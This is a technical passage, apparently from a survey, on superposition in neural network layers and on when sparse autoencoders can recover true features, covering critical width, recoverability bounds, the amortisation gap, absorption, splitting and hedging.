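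The location of the transition comes from an approximation, which compares the cost of representing a feature with the cost of dropping it. Suppose the network represents $r$ of the $n$ features, so that about $kr/n$ represented features are active at a time. Each of them adds its value times an overlap to the reading of every other feature. The Welch bound, in a version for averages, says that the mean squared overlap of $r$ directions in $m$ dimensions is at least $(r-m)/(m(r-1))$. Guo and colleagues assume that training attains this minimum and that the interference is normally distributed, with variance

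$$\frac{kr}{n}\,(\bar{v}^2 + \sigma_v^2)\,\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)} .$$

When $m$ is much smaller than $r$, the last factor is about $1/m$. For example, if $n = 10{,}000$, $k = 50$, and the network represents every feature, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.81 at a width of 100 and 0.24 at a width of 1,000, compared with an average feature value of 1.

Most of this interference falls on features that should read zero, because inactive features outnumber active ones by about $n/k$ to one. The best bias is therefore well below zero, by about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$ standard deviations of the interference, or 3.3 in this example. But the bias also lowers the readings of active features. Lengthening the vectors makes up for this on average, though not for every value, and the remaining error is the main cost of representing a feature. The costs per feature are approximately

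$$L_{\text{drop}} \approx \frac{k}{n}(\bar{v}^2 + \sigma_v^2), \qquad L_{\text{represent}} \approx \frac{2\sigma_v^2 k^2}{nm}\ln\frac{n}{k} .$$

The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width, while the cost of representing it falls as $1/m$ because the overlaps get smaller. So in a narrow layer it is better to drop some features, and in a wide enough layer it is better to represent them all. The change happens at a width of

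$$m^* = c\,k \ln\frac{n}{k} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant of order one. The theory of compressed sensing contains an expression of the same form, for the number of measurements needed to recover a sparse signal.

For 10,000 features with 50 active, $k\ln(n/k)$ is $50 \times \ln 200$, or about 265. The constant is uncertain, but the derivation gives $c = 4\sigma_v^2/(\bar{v}^2+\sigma_v^2)$, which equals 1 for values between 0 and 2. Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks with these settings as fully representing the features at widths of 350 or more. They didn't try to locate the transition precisely, so the formula's estimate is too low by up to about a quarter.

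An error of this size isn't surprising, because the derivation assumes that interference is small compared with the feature values. At a width of 265, the standard deviation of the interference would be about 0.5, and the bias would have to be about $-1.6$, which is larger in size than the average feature value. The formula for $c$ also predicts that the critical width grows when feature values vary more, but in the trained networks it shrinks. Solving the approximation numerically, without the simplifications that lead to the formula, reproduces the observed trend and matches the measured number of represented features well. I trust the general form $k\ln(n/k)$ more than any constant in front of it.

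The formula is much more sensitive to $k$ than to $n$. Doubling the number of features to 20,000 raises the predicted width from 265 to 300, but doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it to 461. The prediction may also depend less than we might expect on which list of features is correct. For the objects with one of 100 colours and one of 100 shapes, $k\ln(n/k)$ is 9.2 whether we count 200 colours and shapes with two active at a time, or 10,000 combinations with one active at a time. This example is only suggestive, because the derivation needs many active features at a time and these features aren't independent.

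### Uneven firing rates

Real features don't all fire equally often. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with firing rates that fall off as a power of the feature's rank, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, while keeping $k$ fixed. The critical width increased with $\alpha$. A model represents the most frequent features first, so it represents all of them only when it is wide enough to include the rarest, which contribute little to the loss. The total loss still fell, because frequent features got a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference.

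A forecaster who uses the average firing rate will therefore underestimate the width a layer needs to represent every feature. The features the layer drops will mostly be rare, which is a problem for anyone using a dictionary to find rare but dangerous behaviour. A layer could still represent a rare feature if it were important enough, but these experiments gave all features the same importance.

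If the rates are uneven enough, the idea of a critical width no longer applies. Represented and dropped features stayed distinct up to an $\alpha$ of about 1, but at an $\alpha$ of 2 the vector lengths varied continuously with rank, so there was no clear line between the two groups. Shi and colleagues report that token frequencies in text have an exponent near 1, which is about where the clear transition ends. It is unknown whether the same holds for features that don't correspond to tokens.

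The critical width also increases when activity comes in bursts, with many features active on some inputs and few on others. Guo and colleagues tested this with the average fixed at 20 active features. The effect must reverse at some point, because a single direction can record the presence of features that always fire together.

### Correlated features

In that experiment, every pair of features was equally correlated. In real data, some features occur together and others exclude each other, and this affects which directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that always fire together and on features that never do. Features that never fire together ended up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes all the interference. Features that always fire together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there wasn't.

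When the layer had even fewer dimensions relative to its features, the network merged the two features of a pair into one direction that represented their sum. With three such pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged at firing rates below about 5%, and all three had merged by about 25%. Merging is a fourth outcome, beyond the three above, because the layer doesn't represent either feature separately but hasn't dropped them entirely. A dictionary trained on this layer could at best find the sum.

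Prieto and colleagues found that correlations matter more in realistic data, where many features vary together. They first trained the toy model on 12 features arranged in a cycle, so that each was most correlated with its neighbours, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle with correlated features next to each other. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. So the number of dimensions can determine whether overlap between the same features is useful or has to be filtered out.

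The circle also has an advantage when training penalises large weights (weight decay). If the network filters out interference with the ReLU, each represented feature needs a vector of length about one, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If it instead projects the data onto the data's $m$ main directions of variation, they add up to only $m$. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 200. In networks trained on word lists from Wikipedia, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. A forecast therefore needs to account for how the network was trained as well as the statistics of its data.

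Correlations can also make it unclear whether a network represents a feature or drops it. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction in one of these networks. The network hardly reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. But in real passages, related words supplied most of the evidence for it, and the network explained more than half of its variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. Counting represented features by vector length could easily miss a feature like this. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when filtering dominates and when features help each other, so correlated data doesn't yet have a counterpart to the formula for the critical width.

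Correlations between features make the geometry more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how well ten separately trained networks agreed on which features overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns of overlap. With 30 features in 10 dimensions, the average agreement between two networks was 0.17 for uncorrelated features, 0.26 for features correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when the correlations extended over the whole set. If features are independent, chance largely determines which ones overlap, so a forecaster can hope to predict how many do but not which.

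A recognisable shape can appear without correlations or superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of pairs of American cities, and its internal vectors for the cities formed a map of the country, even though all pairs of cities occurred together equally often. The map appeared because the network represented two continuous features, a city's coordinates, which fit into two dimensions without superposition.

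### Polysemantic neurons with width to spare

A neuron can come to respond to several features by accident, even when the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using networks with at least as many neurons as features. An L1 penalty on the activations pushed each feature to concentrate on a single neuron, usually the one that responded to it most strongly at the start of training. Sometimes two features started out with the same strongest neuron, so both could end up on it.

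We can estimate how many neurons will end up representing two features. In a layer of $m$ neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$, and $n$ features form about $n^2/2$ pairs. In half of these collisions, the neuron responds to the two features with opposite signs. The ReLU then removes the interference, so nothing in training moves the features to separate neurons. This gives about $n^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and still four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments by Lecomte and colleagues agreed well with this estimate.

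The training data in these experiments had only one feature active at a time, so two features on the same neuron never interfered. If they sometimes fired together, training would tend to separate them to reduce the resulting errors, and the estimate could be much too high. The theory also relies on simplifications that Shi and colleagues describe as stylised, though they add that the effect also appears in trained models.

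A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions, even when the feature directions line up with the neurons.

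## When superposed features can be read back

Suppose a layer has more features than dimensions and we know each feature's direction. Whether we can recover the features' values depends on the layer's width, how many features are active at once, and the decoder (the procedure that turns an activation vector into feature values).

### Two features in one dimension

A layer of width one can represent two independent features by pointing them in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). Shi and colleagues calculate how well two kinds of decoder recover the features in this case.

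One decoder takes $\text{ReLU}(h)$ as the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ as the second. It is right unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and it reports neither. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the fraction of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p} .$$

This is 0.89 at a firing rate of 10% and 0.99 at 1%.

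A linear decoder can only multiply $h$ by one constant and add another. The best choice for the first feature is $h/2 + p$, which explains exactly half of the variance however rare the features are, because the interference becomes rarer at the same rate as the feature. For rare features, its output is about 1/2 when only the first feature is on and about $-1/2$ when only the second is. A low linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent, since a ReLU may recover it almost perfectly.

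### One linear map for every input

How wide must a layer be for one linear map to read all $n$ features when up to $k$ of them can be active together? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, required every reading to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, on every input with at most $k$ active features and values between $-1$ and 1. They proved that a width of order $k^2 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$ is enough. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width of order

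$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

is necessary, so the requirement is nearly quadratic in $k$.

The larger width is enough because random directions overlap by at most $\varepsilon/k$ at a width of order $k^2\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. The $k$ active features then add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference to any reading.

The proof that a much smaller width fails uses an $n \times n$ matrix of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Ideally the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but its rank is at most $m$. If $m$ is too small, some readout must respond to at least $2k$ other features with a strength above $\varepsilon/k$, and at least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. An input that activates only $k$ features whose responses share a sign then gives that readout an error of more than $\varepsilon$.

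That input may never occur, so the result doesn't tell us how well a linear map does on typical inputs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the set of active features, draws the directions at random, and requires all $n$ readings to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Without noise, a width of $(2k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2n/\delta)$ is enough, and this width grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$.

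Even this can be stricter than a user needs. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 of them are active with a value of 1, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or about 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, about 690 inactive features will pass, along with the 100 active ones. A threshold of 0.75 leaves about one false alarm and misses about five active features. The readout would do much worse if some active features had values of, say, 0.3.

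### Solving for the sparse code

A decoder can make more use of the fact that few features are active. Basis pursuit finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the activation vector exactly. It is nonlinear and requires a new optimisation for each input. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every list with at most $k$ active features at a width of order $k \ln(n/k)$, which is the same form as the critical width.

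The usual condition on the directions is the restricted isometry property. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The property holds at order $2k$ if

$$(1-\delta)\,\|\mathbf{f}\|^2 \;\le\; \|W\mathbf{f}\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$$

for every list $\mathbf{f}$ with at most $2k$ nonzero values. In words, $W$ roughly preserves the length of sparse lists. The order is $2k$ because two lists with $k$ active features each can differ in up to $2k$ places. If $W$ preserves the length of their difference, they can't produce the same activation vector. When $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2}-1$, basis pursuit also tolerates noise, in that a small disturbance of the activation vector causes only a small error in the feature values.

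Random directions have this property with high probability once the layer is wide enough. Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put the required width at about $2k\ln(n/k)$. In their simulations with known random directions, recovery became nearly perfect at around that width. For ten million features in 4,096 dimensions, they estimate that about 185 features can be active at once.

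None of this establishes that a trained network's directions have the property. Testing it directly means examining every set of $2k$ features, or about $10^{25}$ sets for 256 features and $k = 8$. The property also may not hold, because correlated features often have overlapping directions in trained toy models and are the most likely to be active together.

### Coherence

It is much easier to check the overlaps of pairs. The coherence $\mu$ of a set of directions of length one is the largest overlap between any two of them:

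$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j| .$$

A classical result guarantees that basis pursuit recovers every list with $k$ active features if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right) .$$

If two different lists gave the same activation vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The other directions, at most $2k-1$ of them, would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it. This requires $(2k-1)\mu \ge 1$, which the condition rules out. The same condition is also enough for basis pursuit to find the right list.

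The Welch bound limits how small the coherence can be. When features far outnumber the $m$ dimensions, this limit is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the certificate can cover at most about $\sqrt{m}/2$ active features, or 32 for a width of 4,096. Recovery may still be possible when the certificate fails, since a single pair of nearly parallel directions is enough to make it fail.

Good spacing isn't enough for recovery either. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a coherence of 1/2, which is the Welch bound, so no three directions in a plane are better spread. But they sum to zero, so three equally active features look the same as none. If values can be negative, even two active features are too many, because $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2 = -\mathbf{w}_3$ means that having the first two features at 1 looks the same as having the third at $-1$. The certificate correctly allows only one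 active feature in this case, since $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$. If values can't be negative, any two active features are recoverable, so the certificate is stricter than necessary.

Features can also be readable when their directions are almost parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding the same large vector to every feature direction and choosing readouts that are nearly perpendicular to that vector. The accuracy of a linear readout depends on how much the readout overlaps with the directions of the other features, so it can be accurate even when the feature directions overlap heavily with each other.

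### The rules in numbers

The table gives the widths for three combinations of $n$ and $k$.

| Features $n$ | Active $k$ | Sparse optimisation, $2k\ln(n/k)$ | One linear map, $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$ | Coherence certificate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 55 | 107 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 230 | 500 | 361 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,842 | 20,000 | 38,100 |

The first row matches Plascencia's synthetic experiment, where the width was 64, so only the sparse-optimisation rule predicts that the features are recoverable there.

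The column for one linear map is the least certain because it sets an unknown constant to 1 and relies on a lower bound that holds only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$. That threshold is 0.07 in the second row but above 2 in the other two, which would allow errors larger than the feature values. Barin Pacela and colleagues also give the figure of 20,000 to argue that a typical width of 4,096 is far too small for linear readout, but this figure is an extrapolation beyond the theorem's conditions. The coherence column gives the smallest width the Welch bound permits, and actual arrangements of directions may need considerably more.

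### What a sparse autoencoder's encoder can read

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder applies one linear map and then a threshold, rather than solving an optimisation problem for each input. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU does not remove the nearly quadratic requirement. If a ReLU output is positive exactly when a feature is on, the linear reading before the ReLU must already separate "on" from "off". This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where the ReLU improved the average accuracy but still failed on the worst input, with both features on. The proof doesn't directly cover TopK encoders, whose threshold changes from input to input.

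So a ReLU encoder needs a width of nearly $k^2$ to be right on every input. If the directions resemble random ones, a width of order $k \ln n$ is enough for most inputs.

Trained dictionaries can have somewhat fewer features active than random ones before a linear readout fails. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined 40 released matrices, of which 24 were sparse autoencoder decoders and the rest were weight matrices from a language model. For each matrix, they calculated how many features must be active before at least one feature can't be recovered by any linear readout with a threshold. For all 40, this number was 4 to 40 lower than for a random matrix of the same shape. The comparison concerns the worst feature on the worst input, and a decoder's directions may not be the network's features.

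### The amortisation gap

Amortisation means encoding every input with the same fixed computation, which takes less computation than solving for each sparse code separately. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

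A ReLU encoder can't always recover feature values, even when the input determines them. Suppose three feature directions are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, values are never negative, and at most two features are active at once. The input then determines every feature's value. The first feature is active everywhere except in the 120-degree wedge between the other two directions, so its latent has to fire across 240 degrees. But a ReLU latent that is silent on an empty input can fire across at most 180 degrees. Reading along the feature directions gives 1 for a feature that is active alone at 1, but only 1/2 for each of two features that are active together at 1.

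O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of a linear map followed by a nonlinearity can't return the correct code for all inputs, although sparse optimisation could. The proof assumes restricted isometry, at least two active features, and inputs that cover every value of each permitted combination of features. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap between the two methods, and such an encoder could still do well on the inputs that occur in practice.

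More elaborate encoders can reduce the gap. O'Neill and colleagues report substantially better codes for little extra computation in tests with synthetic data, such as 16 features in eight dimensions with three active at a time. Vompa added repeated correction steps to a TopK encoder and trained it on activations from two real models. For the image model CLIP, 16 steps raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the explained variance stayed at 99.9%, and putting the reconstructions back into the model damaged its predictions slightly more than it did without the extra steps. An encoder that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution did less than half as much damage as the plain TopK encoder. Vompa attributes this to the language model's few very large activations, which this encoder can remove first. These tests measure reconstruction,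 so they don't show whether the latents are closer to real features.

### New combinations of features

An encoder might do well on its training data by relying on which features usually occur together, and then fail when they occur in new combinations. Barin Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. The first feature was active only alongside features from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside features from the second half in testing. They scored each method by the average correlation between true features and their matched latents, where 1 is perfect.

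With the true directions, optimising separately for each input scored at least 0.83 on the new combinations at every size, up to 10,000 features, so they were readable in principle. Sparse autoencoders scored only about 0.2 to 0.5 even on familiar combinations.

To test whether the encoder was at fault, they kept each autoencoder's learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with per-input optimisation. This mostly didn't restore the lost performance, because better inference can't make up for a dictionary whose directions are wrong. Scores stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for a classical method that learned its own dictionary by alternating between codes and directions. Tuning the optimisation's sparsity penalty helped a little. With 5,000 features, for example, it raised a score from 0.25 to about 0.4, while the true dictionary reached about 0.95.

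TopK was an exception when there were only 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and per-input optimisation on its dictionary scored about 0.87. With 5,000 features, this advantage disappeared.

More training data didn't help the ReLU autoencoders much. With 100 features, 10 active at a time, and a width of 47, the classical method's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU autoencoders levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 samples. A classifier using the classical method's codes correctly predicted whether the first feature was above 0.5 for 88% of the new combinations. A linear probe on the raw activations was right for 68%, and every type of sparse autoencoder did worse than the probe.

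Some of the autoencoders' failure may come from how Barin Pacela and colleagues trained them. In some settings, the ReLU versions activated about 90% of their latents on each input, which suggests that the sparsity penalty was too weak. The classical method also failed at larger sizes, and its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. But those runs used only 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so a typical feature appeared about five times. That may be too few for any method to learn the feature's direction.

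## When the training objective favours the true features

Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a dictionary will learn the directions of the true features (those that generated the activation vectors) only if those directions score better on the training objective than every alternative.

### Why perfect reconstruction is not enough

In a layer of width $m$, a dictionary can reconstruct every activation vector exactly with $2m$ latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of $m$ perpendicular axes. For any vector, one latent in each pair equals the size of the coordinate along its axis and the other is zero. This works however the axes are rotated, so they need not be related to the features. Sparse autoencoders usually have more than $2m$ latents, so perfect reconstruction alone gives no information about the feature directions.

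Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* for features so rare that they fire one at a time. The reconstruction error is then zero if and only if some combination of latents reproduces each feature's direction. In one example with four features, the learned directions meet this condition, but none of them matches a feature's direction.

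The limit on latent activity is what can single out the true directions. If the dictionary's columns $\mathbf{d}_j$ have length one and latents are never negative, then

$$\sum_j z_j \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j\Big\| ,$$

with equality only if all active latents point the same way. So the cheapest code for an activation vector, under an L1 penalty, is a single latent pointing straight at it. When only one feature fires at a time, every activation vector lies along a feature direction, and the penalty favours the true directions. When features fire together, the penalty favours latents that point at their sums, and the true features can win only while the dictionary is too small to cover those sums. Most of the failures below follow from this inequality.

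### When the data determine the directions

A classical condition uses the spark of a set of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2k$, no activation vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active features, by the same subtraction argument used for coherence. Random directions in $m$ dimensions almost surely have a spark of $m+1$, so a width of 64 allows up to 32 active features. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, which allows only one active feature.

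The spark condition makes the codes unique if we already know the feature directions. To find unknown directions, we also need the features to occur in varied combinations. Suppose "French" and "dog" both fire on every input, with varying values. The activation vectors fill a wedge between the two feature directions, but two latents along the edges of any wider wedge containing this one would describe the vectors equally well. If we add inputs that combine "French" with "rain", these lie in a second plane, which meets the first in a single line along the direction of "French".

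*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. The theorem requires that each feature occur in combinations that have no other feature in common, that any two features sometimes occur apart, and that the values within each combination vary freely. The directions must also have the restricted isometry property, but only for unions of two combinations that occur in the data. Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data almost perfectly must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. So if the true features meet these requirements, a trained dictionary that also meets them must nearly match the true features.

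Restricting the property to observed combinations makes it possible to check, which was hopeless for all $10^{25}$ sets in the earlier example. For a set $S$ of latents, the measure Nelson and colleagues use works out to

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} \cos^2\theta_{ij} .$$

For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, $R$ is about 0.10. A TopK dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M had an $R$ of 0.18. Nelson and colleagues' identifiable sparse autoencoder penalises $R$, which lowered it to 0.11. It also lets latents take negative values. When a more elaborate encoder was added, separate training runs agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data, but results on real models were mixed. The penalty could also do harm. Correlated features had overlapping directions in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, and a dictionary that avoids overlap would learn the wrong directions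 for them.

The ordered sparse autoencoder addresses a different ambiguity, the arbitrary order of the latents. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains the first latent to reconstruct as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. According to its theorem, the optimum recovers the true features in order of frequency if the spark exceeds $2k$. But the theorem also needs the features to occur in varied combinations, as the "French" and "dog" example shows. When both features fire on every input, the first latent reconstructs best by pointing into the middle of the wedge, which is neither feature's direction. In a toy model with varied combinations, ordering brought the learned directions much closer to the true ones.

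### When the number of features is unknown

Many of the classical results assume that the researcher knows $n$. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, drop this assumption and require four things instead:

- The number of features active on an input stays bounded, however large $n$ is.
- A feature has a substantial value, on average, when it fires.
- Any two feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
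- For every pair of features, the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The last condition is the most restrictive. It limits co-occurrence to about 6% for 256 features, 1% for 10,000 and 0.1% for a million. Independent features can satisfy it. If 100 of a million features are active, the typical share is 0.01%. But the condition applies to every pair, so a single pair like "New" and "York" violates it. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a violation removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that recovery fails. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 256 features, however, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

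Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem allows more latents than features. Chen and colleagues count the features as identifiable if every alternative dictionary that meets the conditions either matches them or splits each into a group of latents that add up to it. This definition is sensible when $n$ is unknown.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training procedure finds the features when their directions are random. The procedure sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a target rate. The proof requires a very large dictionary. When active features all have the same value, it needs roughly $n\,(1/p)^k$ latents, where $n$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number active at a time and $p$ is the target rate. For 256 features, three active at a time and a target rate of 1%, this is 256 million latents, whereas the simulations used 2,048. The proof also assumes that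 latents learn independently, but in practice a latent that has learned a feature makes the others less likely to learn it.

### Extreme sparsity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an autoencoder that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder, with a ReLU but no bias or sparsity penalty. They assume that features are independent and identically distributed, and that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. If the dictionary has at least $n$ latents, then as the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, the true directions become optimal and the latents equal the true feature values. In this limit, features fire one at a time, and the ReLU sets every latent to zero except the one for the active feature.

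The condition on overlaps excludes most superposition. At most $2m$ directions fit into $m$ dimensions without any positive overlap, so a width of 64 allows at most 128 features. The theorem therefore does not cover the 256 features in Plascencia's experiment, however rare they are.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when the dictionary has exactly $n$ latents. This can't be true in general. If four features point in both directions along the two axes of a plane, four latents along rotated axes also reconstruct everything exactly, as in the opening example. A sparsity penalty would remove this ambiguity, because reconstructing each feature takes two of the rotated latents.

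Cui and colleagues describe two problems, shrinking and vanishing, for features that aren't extremely sparse. If two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions, a dictionary with the true directions outputs 0.2 and 0. If three features spaced 120 degrees apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. For the opposite pair, the layer keeps only the difference between the two values, so no dictionary could do better. For the triangle, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation vector exactly, so the ReLU encoder causes part of the loss.

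Their remedy is to weight the reconstruction error more heavily in coordinates of the activation vector that respond to fewer features. Since the features are unknown, they use variance as a proxy. On synthetic data with low sparsity, this reduced the error in the feature values. On Pythia-160M, it raised a description score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The score measures how accurately written descriptions predict when latents fire, and a dictionary could improve it without getting closer to the true features. Weighting also can't restore feature values that the activation vector doesn't determine.

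### Absorption

Suppose one feature, the child, fires only when another, the parent, does. For example, "short" fires only when "starts with S" does. Let their directions $\mathbf{w}_c$ and $\mathbf{w}_p$ be perpendicular, and let both features have value 1 when active. The activation vector is $\mathbf{w}_p$ for most words starting with S and $\mathbf{w}_p + \mathbf{w}_c$ for "short". A dictionary with the two true directions has an L1 penalty of 1 on most words starting with S and 2 on "short".

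Now let the child's latent take over a share $t$ of the parent's direction, so that it points along $t\,\mathbf{w}_p + \mathbf{w}_c$. On the word "short", this latent needs a value of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$, and the parent's latent has to supply only the remaining $1-t$. The reconstruction stays exact, and the penalty on "short" becomes

$$(1-t) + \sqrt{1+t^2} .$$

It falls from 2 at $t = 0$ to 1.62 at $t = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $t = 1$, where the parent's latent doesn't fire on "short" at all. Other S-words are unaffected. This is feature absorption, and it lowers the loss however rarely the child fires. For the coloured shapes in the first section, enough inputs with only a colour or only a shape gave the true dictionary a lower loss. Here, inputs with the parent alone don't help, because both dictionaries represent them equally well.

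The parent's latent still points in exactly the right direction, but it no longer fires on every word that starts with S, so a researcher who compares only directions would miss the failure. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that recovering a feature's direction does not in general imply recovering when it fires, or the reverse.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that every pair of latents must meet at an optimum, without assuming anything about how the data arose. Consider the inputs on which latent $i$ is off. Among them, $-\cos\theta_{ij}$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

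$$\frac{z_j}{\text{average of } z_j} - 1 ,$$

where the average covers all inputs. If $i$ is a parent and $j$ its child, the child is off whenever the parent is, so this expression always equals $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{ij} = 1$, meaning that the two latents have the same direction. So an optimal dictionary never contains a separate parent and child. Independent sparse features usually pass easily, because each one takes its full range of values while the other is off.

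Dorrell tested this condition on a dictionary for the small language model GPT-2. On text like the dictionary's training data, none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it. A lack of parents and children in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchical features, since the objective removes them either way. Violations appeared on French and German text and on code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical latent did. Checking for violations could thus test, with little compute, whether a dictionary suits the data it is applied to.

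Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by arranging the latents in nested groups and training each group to reconstruct the input on its own. If a small group contains the parent's latent but not the child's, its squared error on "short" is 1 when the parent's latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. This difference keeps the parent's latent firing, provided that it outweighs the sparsity penalty for firing and that the parent ends up in a smaller group than the child.

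### Splitting

When researchers enlarged one early dictionary for a language model, a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as characters) split into separate latents for its digits, its letters and its encoded plain text. A short calculation shows why training might favour such a split over learning a new feature. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of inputs, and its activation vectors have length one but fall into two clusters, 10 degrees to either side of their average direction. A single latent along the average leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 10^\circ$, or 0.03, each time the feature fires. Adding a second latent removes this error and so lowers the average error over all inputs by 0.003. Using that latent for a missing feature of value 1 would instead lower the average error by that feature's firing rate. Splitting the common feature therefore reduces the error more than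 learning a missing feature that fires on less than 0.3% of inputs.

A dictionary can also use spare latents to represent combinations of features, even independent ones, because one latent for a pair has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents, as with "blue square". If two independent features each fire on 1% of inputs, they fire together on only one input in 10,000, so the dictionary gains little from a latent for the pair until it has covered everything more common.

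Dorrell shows that as the dictionary grows, this process continues until the data run out. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every distinct direction from the offset $\mathbf{c}$ to a data point, except for points very close to $\mathbf{c}$. A researcher who wants one latent per feature would therefore need to set $M$ near $n$, which nobody knows. Matryoshka training also helps here, because its small groups have too few latents to use any on narrow features and must learn broad ones. It can keep a latent for base64 alongside the latents for its parts, but the larger groups can still split features further.

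### Too few latents, or the wrong number active

If the dictionary is too small, latents mix features because a latent partly covers a feature that has no latent of its own. This is called hedging. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for "dog" and "labrador", which have perpendicular directions and each have value 1 when active. Labradors appear in half of the inputs with dogs. Ignoring the offset and the penalty, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is tilted 32 degrees from "dog" towards "labrador". If labradors appear in only 10% of those inputs, the tilt is 6 degrees.

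Dorrell's conditions confirm that if an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. A missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error, without mixing into the existing latents, if it varies widely while each of them is off. A small dictionary is therefore less likely to mix features when they are independent. Matryoshka autoencoders are prone to this mixing, called hedging, because each of their small groups is a dictionary with too few latents. The grouping that protects the "dog" latent from absorption can therefore also pull it away from the true "dog" direction.

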